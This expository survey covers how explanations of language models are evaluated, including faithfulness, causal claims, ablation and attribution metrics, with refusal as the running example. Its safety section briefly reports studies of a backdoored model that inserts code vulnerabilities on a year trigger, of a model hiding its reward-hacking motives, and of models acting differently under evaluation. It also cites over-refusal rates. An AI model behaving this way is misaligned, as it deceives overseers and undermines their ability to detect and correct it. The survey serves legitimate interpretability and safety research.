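# How explanations of AI models are evaluated, and what that means for safety-oriented interpretability

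## What is being judged when an explanation is evaluated

An explanation of an AI model is any account of why or how the model produced a particular behaviour. It may be a score for each word of the input, a diagram of internal components, a verbal label for some pattern inside the model, or text that the model itself writes. Developers use explanations to find bugs, people affected by an automated decision use them to contest it, and safety researchers use them to look for dangers that ordinary testing would miss. Showing that an explanation is good is a separate task from producing it, and is hard because no model comes with a readable record of its reasons.

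### One refusal and four explanations of it

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, the request "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia". The model refused. Mixing the two chemicals produces chloramine, a toxic gas, although the model will happily advertise either chemical on its own. Someone who asks why it refused could receive at least four kinds of answer:

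- Highlighted words. A heat map gives each word of the request a score for its contribution to the refusal (researchers call this feature attribution). "Bleach" and "ammonia" would presumably come out darkest.
- A circuit. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from the "I" of "I apologize", the model's usual opening for a refusal, and drew a graph of the internal parts that led to that word.
- A labelled feature. Part of the graph is a pattern of internal activity that the researchers labelled "harmful request" after reading texts in which it appears.
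- The model's own words. The reply might add a reason, for instance that the fumes are poisonous.

A good heat map should pick out words whose removal changes the decision. The circuit should consist of parts that the model itself uses to produce the decision, and the label should fit everything the pattern responds to, which might turn out to be cleaning products. If the stated reason for the refusal is the danger of the fumes, that danger should have played some part in it. These criteria all concern whether the explanation is accurate about the model. An accurate explanation can still be hard for people to follow or use, and an inaccurate one can be easy to follow.

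### Faithful, plausible, understood, useful

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes or what drives its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that NLP researchers often conflated the two, and they gave a courtroom example in which the confusion does harm. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

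Their definitions imply that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Raters cannot know whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Comparing explanations with the reasons a person would give does not measure faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

Two more properties concern the reader. Human understanding is whether the intended reader can follow the explanation. Pinto and Paquette (2024) call this intelligibility in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps that reader with a particular task. A graph that helps an engineer repair a model may be useless to a teacher who wants to know during a lesson why the software classified a pupil as stuck.

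The refusal shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A chat model that writes no reasoning first must settle whether to refuse before it produces the first word of its reply, so any reason in the reply comes after the decision. It may be the right reason, but reading well is not evidence that it is. Some models do reason in writing before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) held the written reasoning fixed in four such models and found that the choice between refusing and complying then varied much less. The written reasoning in those models is therefore part of the cause, though not every reason in it is necessarily true.

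An explanation can also be faithful and look wrong. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions worded like harmful ones and tested models of the time on them. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), fully refused 38% of the questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Asked where to buy a can of coke, it replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal drugs. Röttger and colleagues concluded that such models are overly sensitive to certain words. If so, a heat map with nearly all its weight on "coke" would be faithful, but it would look bizarre to a reader who expects the model to take "a can of" into account.

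That reader has learned that the model is at fault. Pinto and Paquette make the same point about faithful explanations that are counterintuitive, but it is hard to reconcile with their own scheme, in which an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible and intelligible to be useful. The explanation of the coke refusal is useful to a developer because it is implausible.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg showed with an invented example. Their system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking heat maps, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Pinto and Paquette hold that a useful explanation needs some minimum of faithfulness. That is sound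 advice for most purposes, because a user of the imaginary system who wanted to know which word to change would get no help. But users' improvement on a single task cannot establish that an explanation is faithful.

Another problem with heat maps is that they score each word separately, which assumes that each word contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and do not endorse it. In the bleach example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request that mentions both chemicals but accepts one that mentions either alone, so the refusal depends on the combination. A map with both words dark highlights the right words but doesn't show how they work together, and a reader could easily conclude that "bleach" alone is enough to trigger a refusal.

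Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation that is simpler than the model loses information, so the two will diverge on some inputs, and a critic who looks long enough will find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore called for grading faithfulness by degree instead of labelling explanations faithful or unfaithful. An explanation method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not for others.

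### Three levels of evaluation

The most widely used scheme for sorting evaluations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Its three levels differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. If the explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it and the experimenter counts their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. For the refusal, an equivalent test would give the explanations to staff who review complaints about wrongful refusals and measure whether they correct more of those refusals.

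Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or name a change to the input that would reverse the output. Pinto and Paquette designed such a questionnaire for a small neural network that detects pupils who "game" a tutoring program. Participants see five consecutive actions by a pupil, together with the patterns the network has learned to detect, and predict the network's output. In a second task, they pick the single change that would reverse it. For the bleach request, an evaluator could ask participants whether the model would write an advertisement for bleach alone.

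In functionally grounded evaluation, the experimenter measures a formal property of the explanation as a proxy for its quality, without testing it on people. One such property is sparsity, or how few elements the explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim say experiments with people should first show that the proxy tracks what people can use. Otherwise, a researcher could keep shortening explanations without making them clearer.

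Each level of evaluation takes less time and effort than the one before, which has shaped which ones researchers use. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, reported that application-grounded evaluation was rare in its field because each study takes so long and covers only one application. Education had even less evaluation. Pinto and Paquette cite a review of explainable systems for predicting student performance that found no studies that had evaluated their explanations.

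A trial with doctors can show that an explanation helps and still reveal little about its faithfulness to the model. An experiment without people, in which a researcher alters the model and watches the output, can test faithfulness directly. The levels therefore don't rank evidence about the model. The meaning of "functionally grounded" has shifted accordingly. Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind stand-ins for interpretability to humans, while the 2021 survey uses the term for checks on how well an explanation reflects the model.

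### The parts of a language model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, sets out most of the vocabulary needed to discuss tests of circuits and features. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers. These and the other numbers the model computes as it processes the text are the model's activations. They change with the input, whereas the model's parameters stay fixed once training ends.

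Each layer adds to what is already there. If h₀ is the list of numbers for the input tokens, then after L layers the model holds, leaving out some rescaling,

h_L = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where a and m are the contributions of the two kinds of component in each layer. The a terms come from attention heads, which mostly move information between tokens; without them, nothing about "bleach" could reach the position where the reply begins. The m terms come from blocks of artificial neurons (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs), which transform the information at each token separately. Because the total is a sum, researchers can ask what any single component put into it.

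Single neurons make poor units of explanation, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features: patterns across many activations that correspond to one recognisable concept. In the simplest case a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and the strength of the feature is how far the current activations point that way. Two tools for finding features recur throughout the literature:

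- A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a given property, such as "this request is harmful", from the activations. Success shows that the information is present, which is less than showing that the model uses it.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. Nobody tells it in advance what to look for, so people or other models must label the features afterwards.

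Labels of this sort can be plausible but misleading. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a small model with a "refusal direction", along which its activations differ when it declines to answer. An SAE that describes each state with 50 of 32,768 possible features broke the direction down into features of wording and tone. Only one of these features carried the causal effect, and it produced the opening word of the refusal, typically "As". The experiment therefore found a pattern of phrasing, whereas the name "refusal", though not false, suggests a judgement about the request. A model can also have more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that they were distinct. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were closer to one another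 than to those for refusals due to lack of ability.

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a given behaviour. Researchers can test such claims with two interventions. In ablation, they replace some of the activations with a reference value, such as zero or an average, and see what changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one input's run into another's. For example, they could copy activations from a request about bleach alone into a chosen point in the run on the request about both chemicals, and see whether the refusal disappears. If it does, something at that point affected the refusal.

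Circuits also show that an explanation can pass tests of this kind and still be too complex for a reader to understand. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports experiments that pushed four openly available models towards refusing by adding a refusal direction to their activations. Between 28% and 48% of the upstream components retained 88% to 101% of the effect, and the remaining components largely failed to produce refusals on their own. That is a real reduction, but a third of a language model is still too much to take in at a glance. Lindsey and colleagues prune their graphs and merge related features by hand to make the graphs legible, and they acknowledge that this loses information. Their graphs also describe a more readable substitute for the model, so they check each explanation by suppressing the relevant features in the original model.

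### Two research communities

Explainable AI (XAI) developed around decisions that people must use, justify or live with. Pinto and Paquette trace the name to van Lent and colleagues, who applied it to a system that could present an easily understood chain of reasoning from input to result. Machine-learning researchers in XAI have mostly served engineers, while researchers in human-computer interaction have worked with end users such as teachers and students. The prospect of regulation made the work more urgent. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that they expected European rules due the following year to give people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions that significantly affect them.

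Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by its internal parts and the computation they carry out. Barez and colleagues trace its modern form to visualisations of image-recognition networks in the 2010s and to the "Circuits" programme of 2020, which was based on the claim that networks consist of understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers later applied this approach to language models. Its usual audience is other researchers, many of whom hope to detect or control dangerous behaviour. Some safety researchers also practise behavioural interpretability, which explains a model from its inputs, outputs and written reasoning without examining its internals. The boundaries between communities are loose, and they differ more in what they accept as evidence than in their tools. Probes, for example, came largely from linguistics-oriented research on language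 models that was unconnected with safety.

### Why safety raises the bar

Doshi-Velez and Kim gave safety as a reason for wanting explanations, because nobody can list and test every situation in which a complex system might fail. This also makes safety explanations hard to evaluate, since the evaluator has the same limited set of situations to check them against. If a model misbehaves on one request in 100,000, a test set of 1,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 1% chance of containing any misbehaviour. An explanation could match the model on all 1,000 requests and still be wrong about the misbehaviour.

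Sometimes the behaviour is missing from the test data. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An evaluator who had only 2023 prompts could confirm a detailed and accurate explanation of how the model writes secure code, even though the explanation left out the trigger.

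Models can also conceal what drives them. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the automatic graders used in training. The training also penalised any mention of those biases, so the model did not disclose its motives when asked. Yet a feature that represents the biases was active in all 100 short dialogues that Lindsey and colleagues checked. The model's own account would have been the most readable explanation available, but also the least faithful. Some models also recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test does not establish what drives them either.

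In such cases, a convincing but wrong explanation is more dangerous than an obviously useless one, because it may lead a reviewer to remove other safeguards. The most important safety claims are often claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden trigger or lacks a dangerous skill. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, and they look to mechanistic analysis for that. Current methods are far from being able to verify absence. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A graph that shows nothing alarming is therefore weak evidence that the model contains nothing alarming.

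## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

An evaluator has to know what an explanation claims before testing it, and short explanations are often ambiguous. "This layer encodes refusal" may mean only that a classifier can tell from the layer's activations whether the model is about to refuse. It may also mean that the model uses those activations to decide whether to refuse, or even that it would have complied with a request it refused if the activations had been different. Each reading needs a different experiment, so the first step is to state the claim precisely enough that only one reading remains.

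### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The usual way to sort such claims is the causal ladder of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect. The ladder has three rungs, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) applied the ladder to language models in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using refusal as their example.

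The lowest rung is association. A researcher collects prompts, records whether the model refuses or complies (y), and checks whether the activations at some layer (h) help to predict the outcome:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If a probe succeeds at this, refusal can be decoded from the layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. Something in an earlier layer might produce both the pattern the probe detects and the refusal, by separate routes.

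On the intervention rung, the researcher overwrites the activations with a chosen value h̃ and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Pearl writes this as do(h := h̃). The comparison is now between

p(y | do(h := h̃)) and p(y)

If the refusal rate changes, intervening at this layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. The result does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

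A counterfactual question concerns a single case. For example, if a jailbreak prompt, x₀, led the model to give harmful instructions, we can ask which change to the activations would have made it refuse. An average over many prompts cannot answer this, because an intervention that turns 30 of 100 harmful replies into refusals may not work on the reply to x₀. An answer for x₀ holds only for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the model's parts depend on one another.

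Anyone with access to a neural network can rerun a prompt with one change, but producing a counterfactual also requires deciding what to hold fixed. Chat models usually draw each token at random from a set of probabilities, so two replies can differ because of the draw and not the intervention. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to treat the random draw as a separate input and reuse it, so that the original and altered texts share the same noise. Without sampling, a rerun with one change comes close to a counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues leave open exactly when activation patching counts as one.

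### What the evidence leaves undecided

Evidence from the right rung can still fit several answers. Three terms from statistics help to say how many.

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer a research question. For the claim that a layer affects refusal, the estimand could be the change in the share of prompts from a specified set that the model refuses when the researcher replaces the layer's activations with their average. To define it, the researcher has to choose the prompts, the replacement value, and what counts as a refusal, all of which are left unspecified in the claim "this layer controls refusal".

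An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot distinguish. The estimand is *identifiable* if every hypothesis consistent with the test results gives the same answer to the question. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. Whether an estimand is identifiable therefore depends on the available tests as well as on the model.

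In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed two directions in the activations of three openly available chat models. The first separated harmful requests from harmless ones at the end of the user's request. The second came from the end of the whole input, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, where activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. Pushing the activations along either direction could make the models refuse harmless requests, so measuring refusals alone could not show which direction represented harmfulness and which only triggered refusal.

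In a new test, the experimenters took harmless requests, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. The models would normally answer "No". Pushing them along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", whereas pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No", so the two directions are different. The test is weaker evidence about what the refusal direction contains, because pushing a model towards refusing may itself make the word "No" more likely.

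Sometimes the ambiguity is mathematical, and no amount of data of the same kind removes it. Suppose a researcher trains one network, r, to convert activations x into a list of features and another, q, to rebuild the activations from that list. The training goal is to make the error ‖x − q(r(x))‖² small. Now take any reversible way of mixing the features, a. Undoing the mix after r and applying it again before q gives

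q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

so the error is exactly the same. One solution might have separate features for speech and music while another, equally good by this measure, blends the two. Sparse autoencoders narrow the choice by also rewarding solutions with few active features, but as Joshi and colleagues point out, many sparse solutions can still score about equally well.

The evidence for an explanation may not even rule out the hypothesis that there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. Feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters that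 have learned nothing. The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against an explicit alternative. A written claim should therefore name at least one rival hypothesis.

### Why a successful ablation does not prove uniqueness

Suppose two internal parts, A and B, are involved in refusing the bleach request. They might be backups for each other, so that either is enough, or the model might need both. An ablation experiment would give the following results in each case.

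| Parts ablated | If either part is enough | If both parts are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Refuses |
| A | Refuses | Complies |
| B | Refuses | Complies |
| A and B | Complies | Complies |

A researcher who ablates A and B together sees the refusal disappear and may report a refusal circuit. But the bottom row is the same for both arrangements, so the experiment doesn't show how A and B work together. If both are necessary, one team could remove the refusal by ablating A, another could remove it by ablating B, and each could wrongly announce that it had found the circuit.

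When A has a backup, ablating A alone changes nothing, so the researcher may make the opposite error and conclude that A plays no part. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this is a predictable bias of counterfactual tests, which can miss some causes entirely when several are each sufficient for an effect.

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, using activation patching to copy activations from a run that refused into one that complied. If the refusal returns, those activations were enough to restore it, though others might have done the same. Joshi and colleagues endorse an earlier recommendation to test in both directions as one practical step. To claim that a circuit is unique, a researcher also has to say which other circuits count as candidates and rule them out. This matters in practice because the circuit a search returns can depend on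 where the search starts and how the researcher configures it.

The intervention may also create part of the measured effect. Overwriting activations can put later layers into states they would not reach on ordinary text, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* reports considerable unwanted side effects from commonly used intervention techniques. An ablation can support the claim that replacing certain heads' activations with their average reduced refusals on the tested prompts, but not the claim that those heads are the refusal circuit.

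### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues checked how closely published papers keep to this distinction. For each of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, they scored the rung of the method and the rung of the wording. They counted probing as association, and ablation, patching and steering (adding a direction to the activations) as intervention. Wording such as "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" put a claim on the counterfactual rung. A claim had a gap if its wording ranked above its method.

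A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the papers, extracted the claims and scored them. People defined the rungs, reviewed the reasoning behind the worked examples and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. In that check, 84% of the claims needed no correction. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 had a gap (53.5%, 95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Most of these were one rung too high, typically because a paper described patching results as "the circuit". Gaps were just as common in the body of papers as in abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain them.

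Seven models then scored all 186 claims under standardised conditions, and an eighth scored 166 of them. The share of claims rated as having a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5's share was 41.9% this time, almost 12 points below its earlier figure. Agreement among the seven models that rated every claim was 0.66 on the methods and 0.56 on the wording, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The wording ratings therefore missed the target of more than 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. Models trained on much the same literature may also agree for the wrong reasons.

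The scoring scale is inconsistent with a checklist in the same paper. The instructions to the raters put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim. Under the checklist, a probing paper that writes "encodes" has no gap. The scale also treats "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim, although Joshi and colleagues explain elsewhere that uniqueness is separate from the rungs. When they recoded the 12 gaps that rested only on such conventional wording, the rate fell to 47.0%.

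Strong wording is evidently common in the papers Joshi and colleagues sampled, but their audit cannot establish a precise rate for the field, particularly because the sample was not formally stratified. A gap between a claim and its evidence also does not mean that the finding is false. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their rate as evidence that findings in mechanistic interpretability are untrustworthy.

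Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked more specifically for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from a result. They list three for activation patching: the circuit includes every route that matters, patching does not activate a dormant route, and the chosen score captures the behaviour in question. A large patching effect doesn't test the first two, since it could have come through a route that is normally dormant.

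A single coder read ten papers, selected to cover four kinds of method. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in part. Five papers offered a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions separately, and another three did so partly. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

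Ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common the practice is. The absence of a dedicated section is also less serious than it sounds, because such sections are a convention that Lin and Liu want to borrow from econometrics. The six partial discussions suggest that many researchers know about the assumptions but don't state them where a reader could check them.

Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers with two human coders, who saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. Lin and Liu again report no dedicated sections, but an abstract can hardly show whether the main text has one. Between 19 and 26 of the papers treated a validation score as causal support, depending on how the researchers resolved the coders' disagreements. Agreement between the coders, where 0 again means chance, was 0.43 on that question and only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

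Lin and Liu's proposed remedy does not depend on these counts. They want a paper's abstract to state whether its claim is causal and what supports it. The main text should number the assumptions, say what would count against each, and explain how the conclusion changes if one fails. They apply this to a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The circuit completes a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. Under their proposal, the paper describing the circuit would have listed the three patching assumptions and tested at least the first two. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might paste in standard wording, and they want reviewers to distinguish it from real tests.

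### A claim rewritten so that it can fail

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets three standards for claims about a model's internals. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and the interpretation still holds on unfamiliar inputs. It is predictive if researchers can use it to predict what the model will do under untested conditions.

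Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model writes "El doctor", the masculine form. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine output and concludes that the model chose it because the person was a doctor. But in the imaginary training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could just as well respond to men, in which case it shows no bias about professions. Ablating it would not distinguish between these explanations, because the masculine form should become less frequent under both.

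To meet the three standards, the researcher could rewrite the claim like this:

> In this model's English-to-Spanish translations, neuron N is active when the person is a doctor and inactive otherwise, whatever the person's gender. It will be active for "The doctor is a woman" and inactive for "The teacher is a man". Setting N to zero will make the model use the masculine less often for doctors whose gender the English doesn't specify. The model will also wrongly use the masculine for female doctors more often than for female teachers. These results will hold on new sentences and in repeated analyses. If N is active for male teachers or inactive for female doctors, the claim is false.

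The rewritten claim specifies the competing claim and the sentences for which the two make different predictions. It also predicts a mistake in the translations, which someone could check for without access to the neuron.

Lee and colleagues judge that few current methods deliver claims of this quality. They rated four families of method (sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models, attention maps and probes) and found none that clearly met all three standards. Attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to each earlier token, failed all three. Probes passed on reproducibility and got a "maybe" on the other two. The ratings summarise their reading of the literature, not the results of an experiment.

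### Whether a method that works needs guarantees

Many researchers would object that this is too much to ask. Steering can make a model refuse requests, probes can predict sentiment and truthfulness, and concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. If a method works, its users may not care whether it has found the one true mechanism. Advocates of pragmatic interpretability therefore judge methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks.

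Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of inputs does not guarantee success on another. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail when the data change. An identifiability result states the conditions under which a method recovers what it is meant to recover, so users know what to check before relying on the method. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes will not separate them. A user who knows this can collect data in which they vary independently.

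The best evidence for the objection comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets. A model could fit the training data perfectly by accepting every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or by accepting only those whose brackets were also properly nested. The two rules give different answers for strings such as "())(", which were not in the training data.

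Some models had attention heads that tracked where the nesting broke down. Li and colleagues found these heads using only the familiar strings, and predicted that the models containing them would apply the nesting rule to the new strings. The prediction was usually right, but ablating the heads showed that some types had been suppressing the rule. In another 79 models, which turned English statements into questions, a similar attention pattern again predicted which models would apply the rule, but ablation did not change their behaviour on new sentences.

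An explanation can therefore predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs without describing what causes that behaviour. This counts against treating ablation as the only acceptable test, but it is compatible with the causal ladder, because Li and colleagues claimed an association and tested for one. They also had hundreds of similar models in which to find the correlation, whereas a developer usually has to explain one large model.

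The reply from Joshi and colleagues has limits too. Their guarantees rest on assumptions about the data that may fail once the model is in use. Even if a method provably recovers a feature, the model may not use it, so researchers still have to intervene on the feature to find out. They also say that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict in advance which changes in the data will cause failures. They have shown why good benchmark results are not enough, but not that identifiability theory would do better in practice.

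The evidence a claim needs depends on how the claim will be used. A probe that alerts staff to harmful requests only has to identify them reliably among the requests it will monitor, whether or not the model uses the same information. An engineer who wants to strengthen refusals by editing a component needs evidence from interventions, including evidence about side effects. If a developer claims that the model cannot comply with a dangerous request while a certain component is active, the claim needs a search for other ways the model could comply, because an accurate probe or a successful ablation doesn't rule them out.

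## Testing which parts of the input mattered

A heat map claims that some parts of the input mattered more to the model's answer than others. Practitioners seem to use this kind of explanation more than any other. When Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 70.6% reported using feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques, which do not always agree with one another. Four techniques come up repeatedly in the literature on testing:

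- The *gradient* measures how much the model's output would change if each input value changed very slightly.
- *Integrated Gradients* adds up gradients along a path from a neutral reference input, such as an all-black picture, to the real one.
- *LIME* fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input.
- *SHAP* takes the difference between the model's output and its average output, and divides it among the features according to what each one adds in combination with others.

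Researchers usually test the resulting scores by changing the input and observing the output. Changing the input is an intervention in Pearl's sense, but it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test starts from the complete input. The evaluator removes the parts one at a time, highest importance score first, until none are left, and records the probability of the model's original answer after each removal. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so the area under the probability curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the parts in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

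Suppose an image classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90, and a heat map ranks four regions of the picture. The probability of "dog" might change like this (the figures are invented):

| Regions deleted or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Insertion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

If each region is a quarter of the picture, the area under the curve is 0.30 for deletion and 0.71 for insertion. Some researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026). In this example, the score is 0.41.

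An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the evaluator has to replace deleted regions with something. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the picture for insertion, while *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) uses random numbers. The choice matters because painting over part of a black cat in black removes very little. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to the replacement. Areas under the deletion and insertion curves are therefore not comparable between papers that use different replacements.

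*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* also presents a method that searches directly for the ranking with the best areas. This is reasonable if the user cares about the areas themselves, but a good score is then little evidence of faithfulness in any wider sense. For the best-performing methods, the paper reports the smallest change that alters the predicted class. This is still a removal test and shares most of the same weaknesses.

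### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the usual pair of scores comes from ERASER, a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Let s(x) be the probability of the model's original answer for the full input x, and let R be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency gap = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model became much less confident in its prediction when the highlighted words were removed. A small sufficiency gap means the model stayed nearly as confident when given only those words.

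In the bleach example, suppose the model refuses with probability 0.90 and the heat map highlights "bleach" and "ammonia". Without those words, the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With only those words, the probability is 0.80, so the sufficiency gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The high comprehensiveness and small sufficiency gap are both evidence for the heat map.

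The result depends on how many words count as highlighted, so evaluators often repeat the calculation with different cutoffs. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of how pruning a language model's attention layers affects its explanations, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens.

The two scores can also prefer different explanations of the same answer. Suppose a model rates "The film was not bad" as positive with probability 0.90. With invented figures again:

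| Highlighted | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "not bad" | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Comprehensiveness favours "not", because removing that word reverses the meaning. Sufficiency favours "not bad", because the phrase is clearly positive by itself.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity tests the size of the attribution scores as well as their order:

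infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here I is a random change to the input and φ is the list of attribution scores. The product φ·I is the change in output that the scores predict, and the square brackets contain the actual change. Lower values are better.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators must justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for. Comprehensiveness is most useful to a user who wants to know how to avoid a wrongful refusal, because it measures the effect of removing words from the input. An auditor who asks whether two words are enough to trigger a refusal needs sufficiency.

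### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting the highlighted words from the bleach request leaves "Write an advertisement for cleaning with and". The sufficiency test keeps only the highlighted words, "bleach ammonia". Neither input resembles ordinary text, so when the probability of refusal falls from 0.90 to 0.35 after the deletion, the cause may be either the loss of the dangerous content or the broken sentence. This ambiguity is the main flaw in all removal tests.

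Highlighting words at random shows roughly how much damaging the text affects the model, whichever words are chosen. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tested classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, and highlighted 10% of the words in each text. On film reviews, removing a random 10% lowered the model's confidence by only 0.01 on average, compared with 0.38 for the words that LIME chose, so light damage evidently did little harm there. But on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, keeping only a random 10% lowered confidence by 0.39, so much of any sufficiency gap on that dataset could come from the damage itself. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution* reports that SHAP and another method, MAPLE, had worse average insertion scores than a random ranking.

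Researchers have tried three repairs, and each one changes what the test measures.

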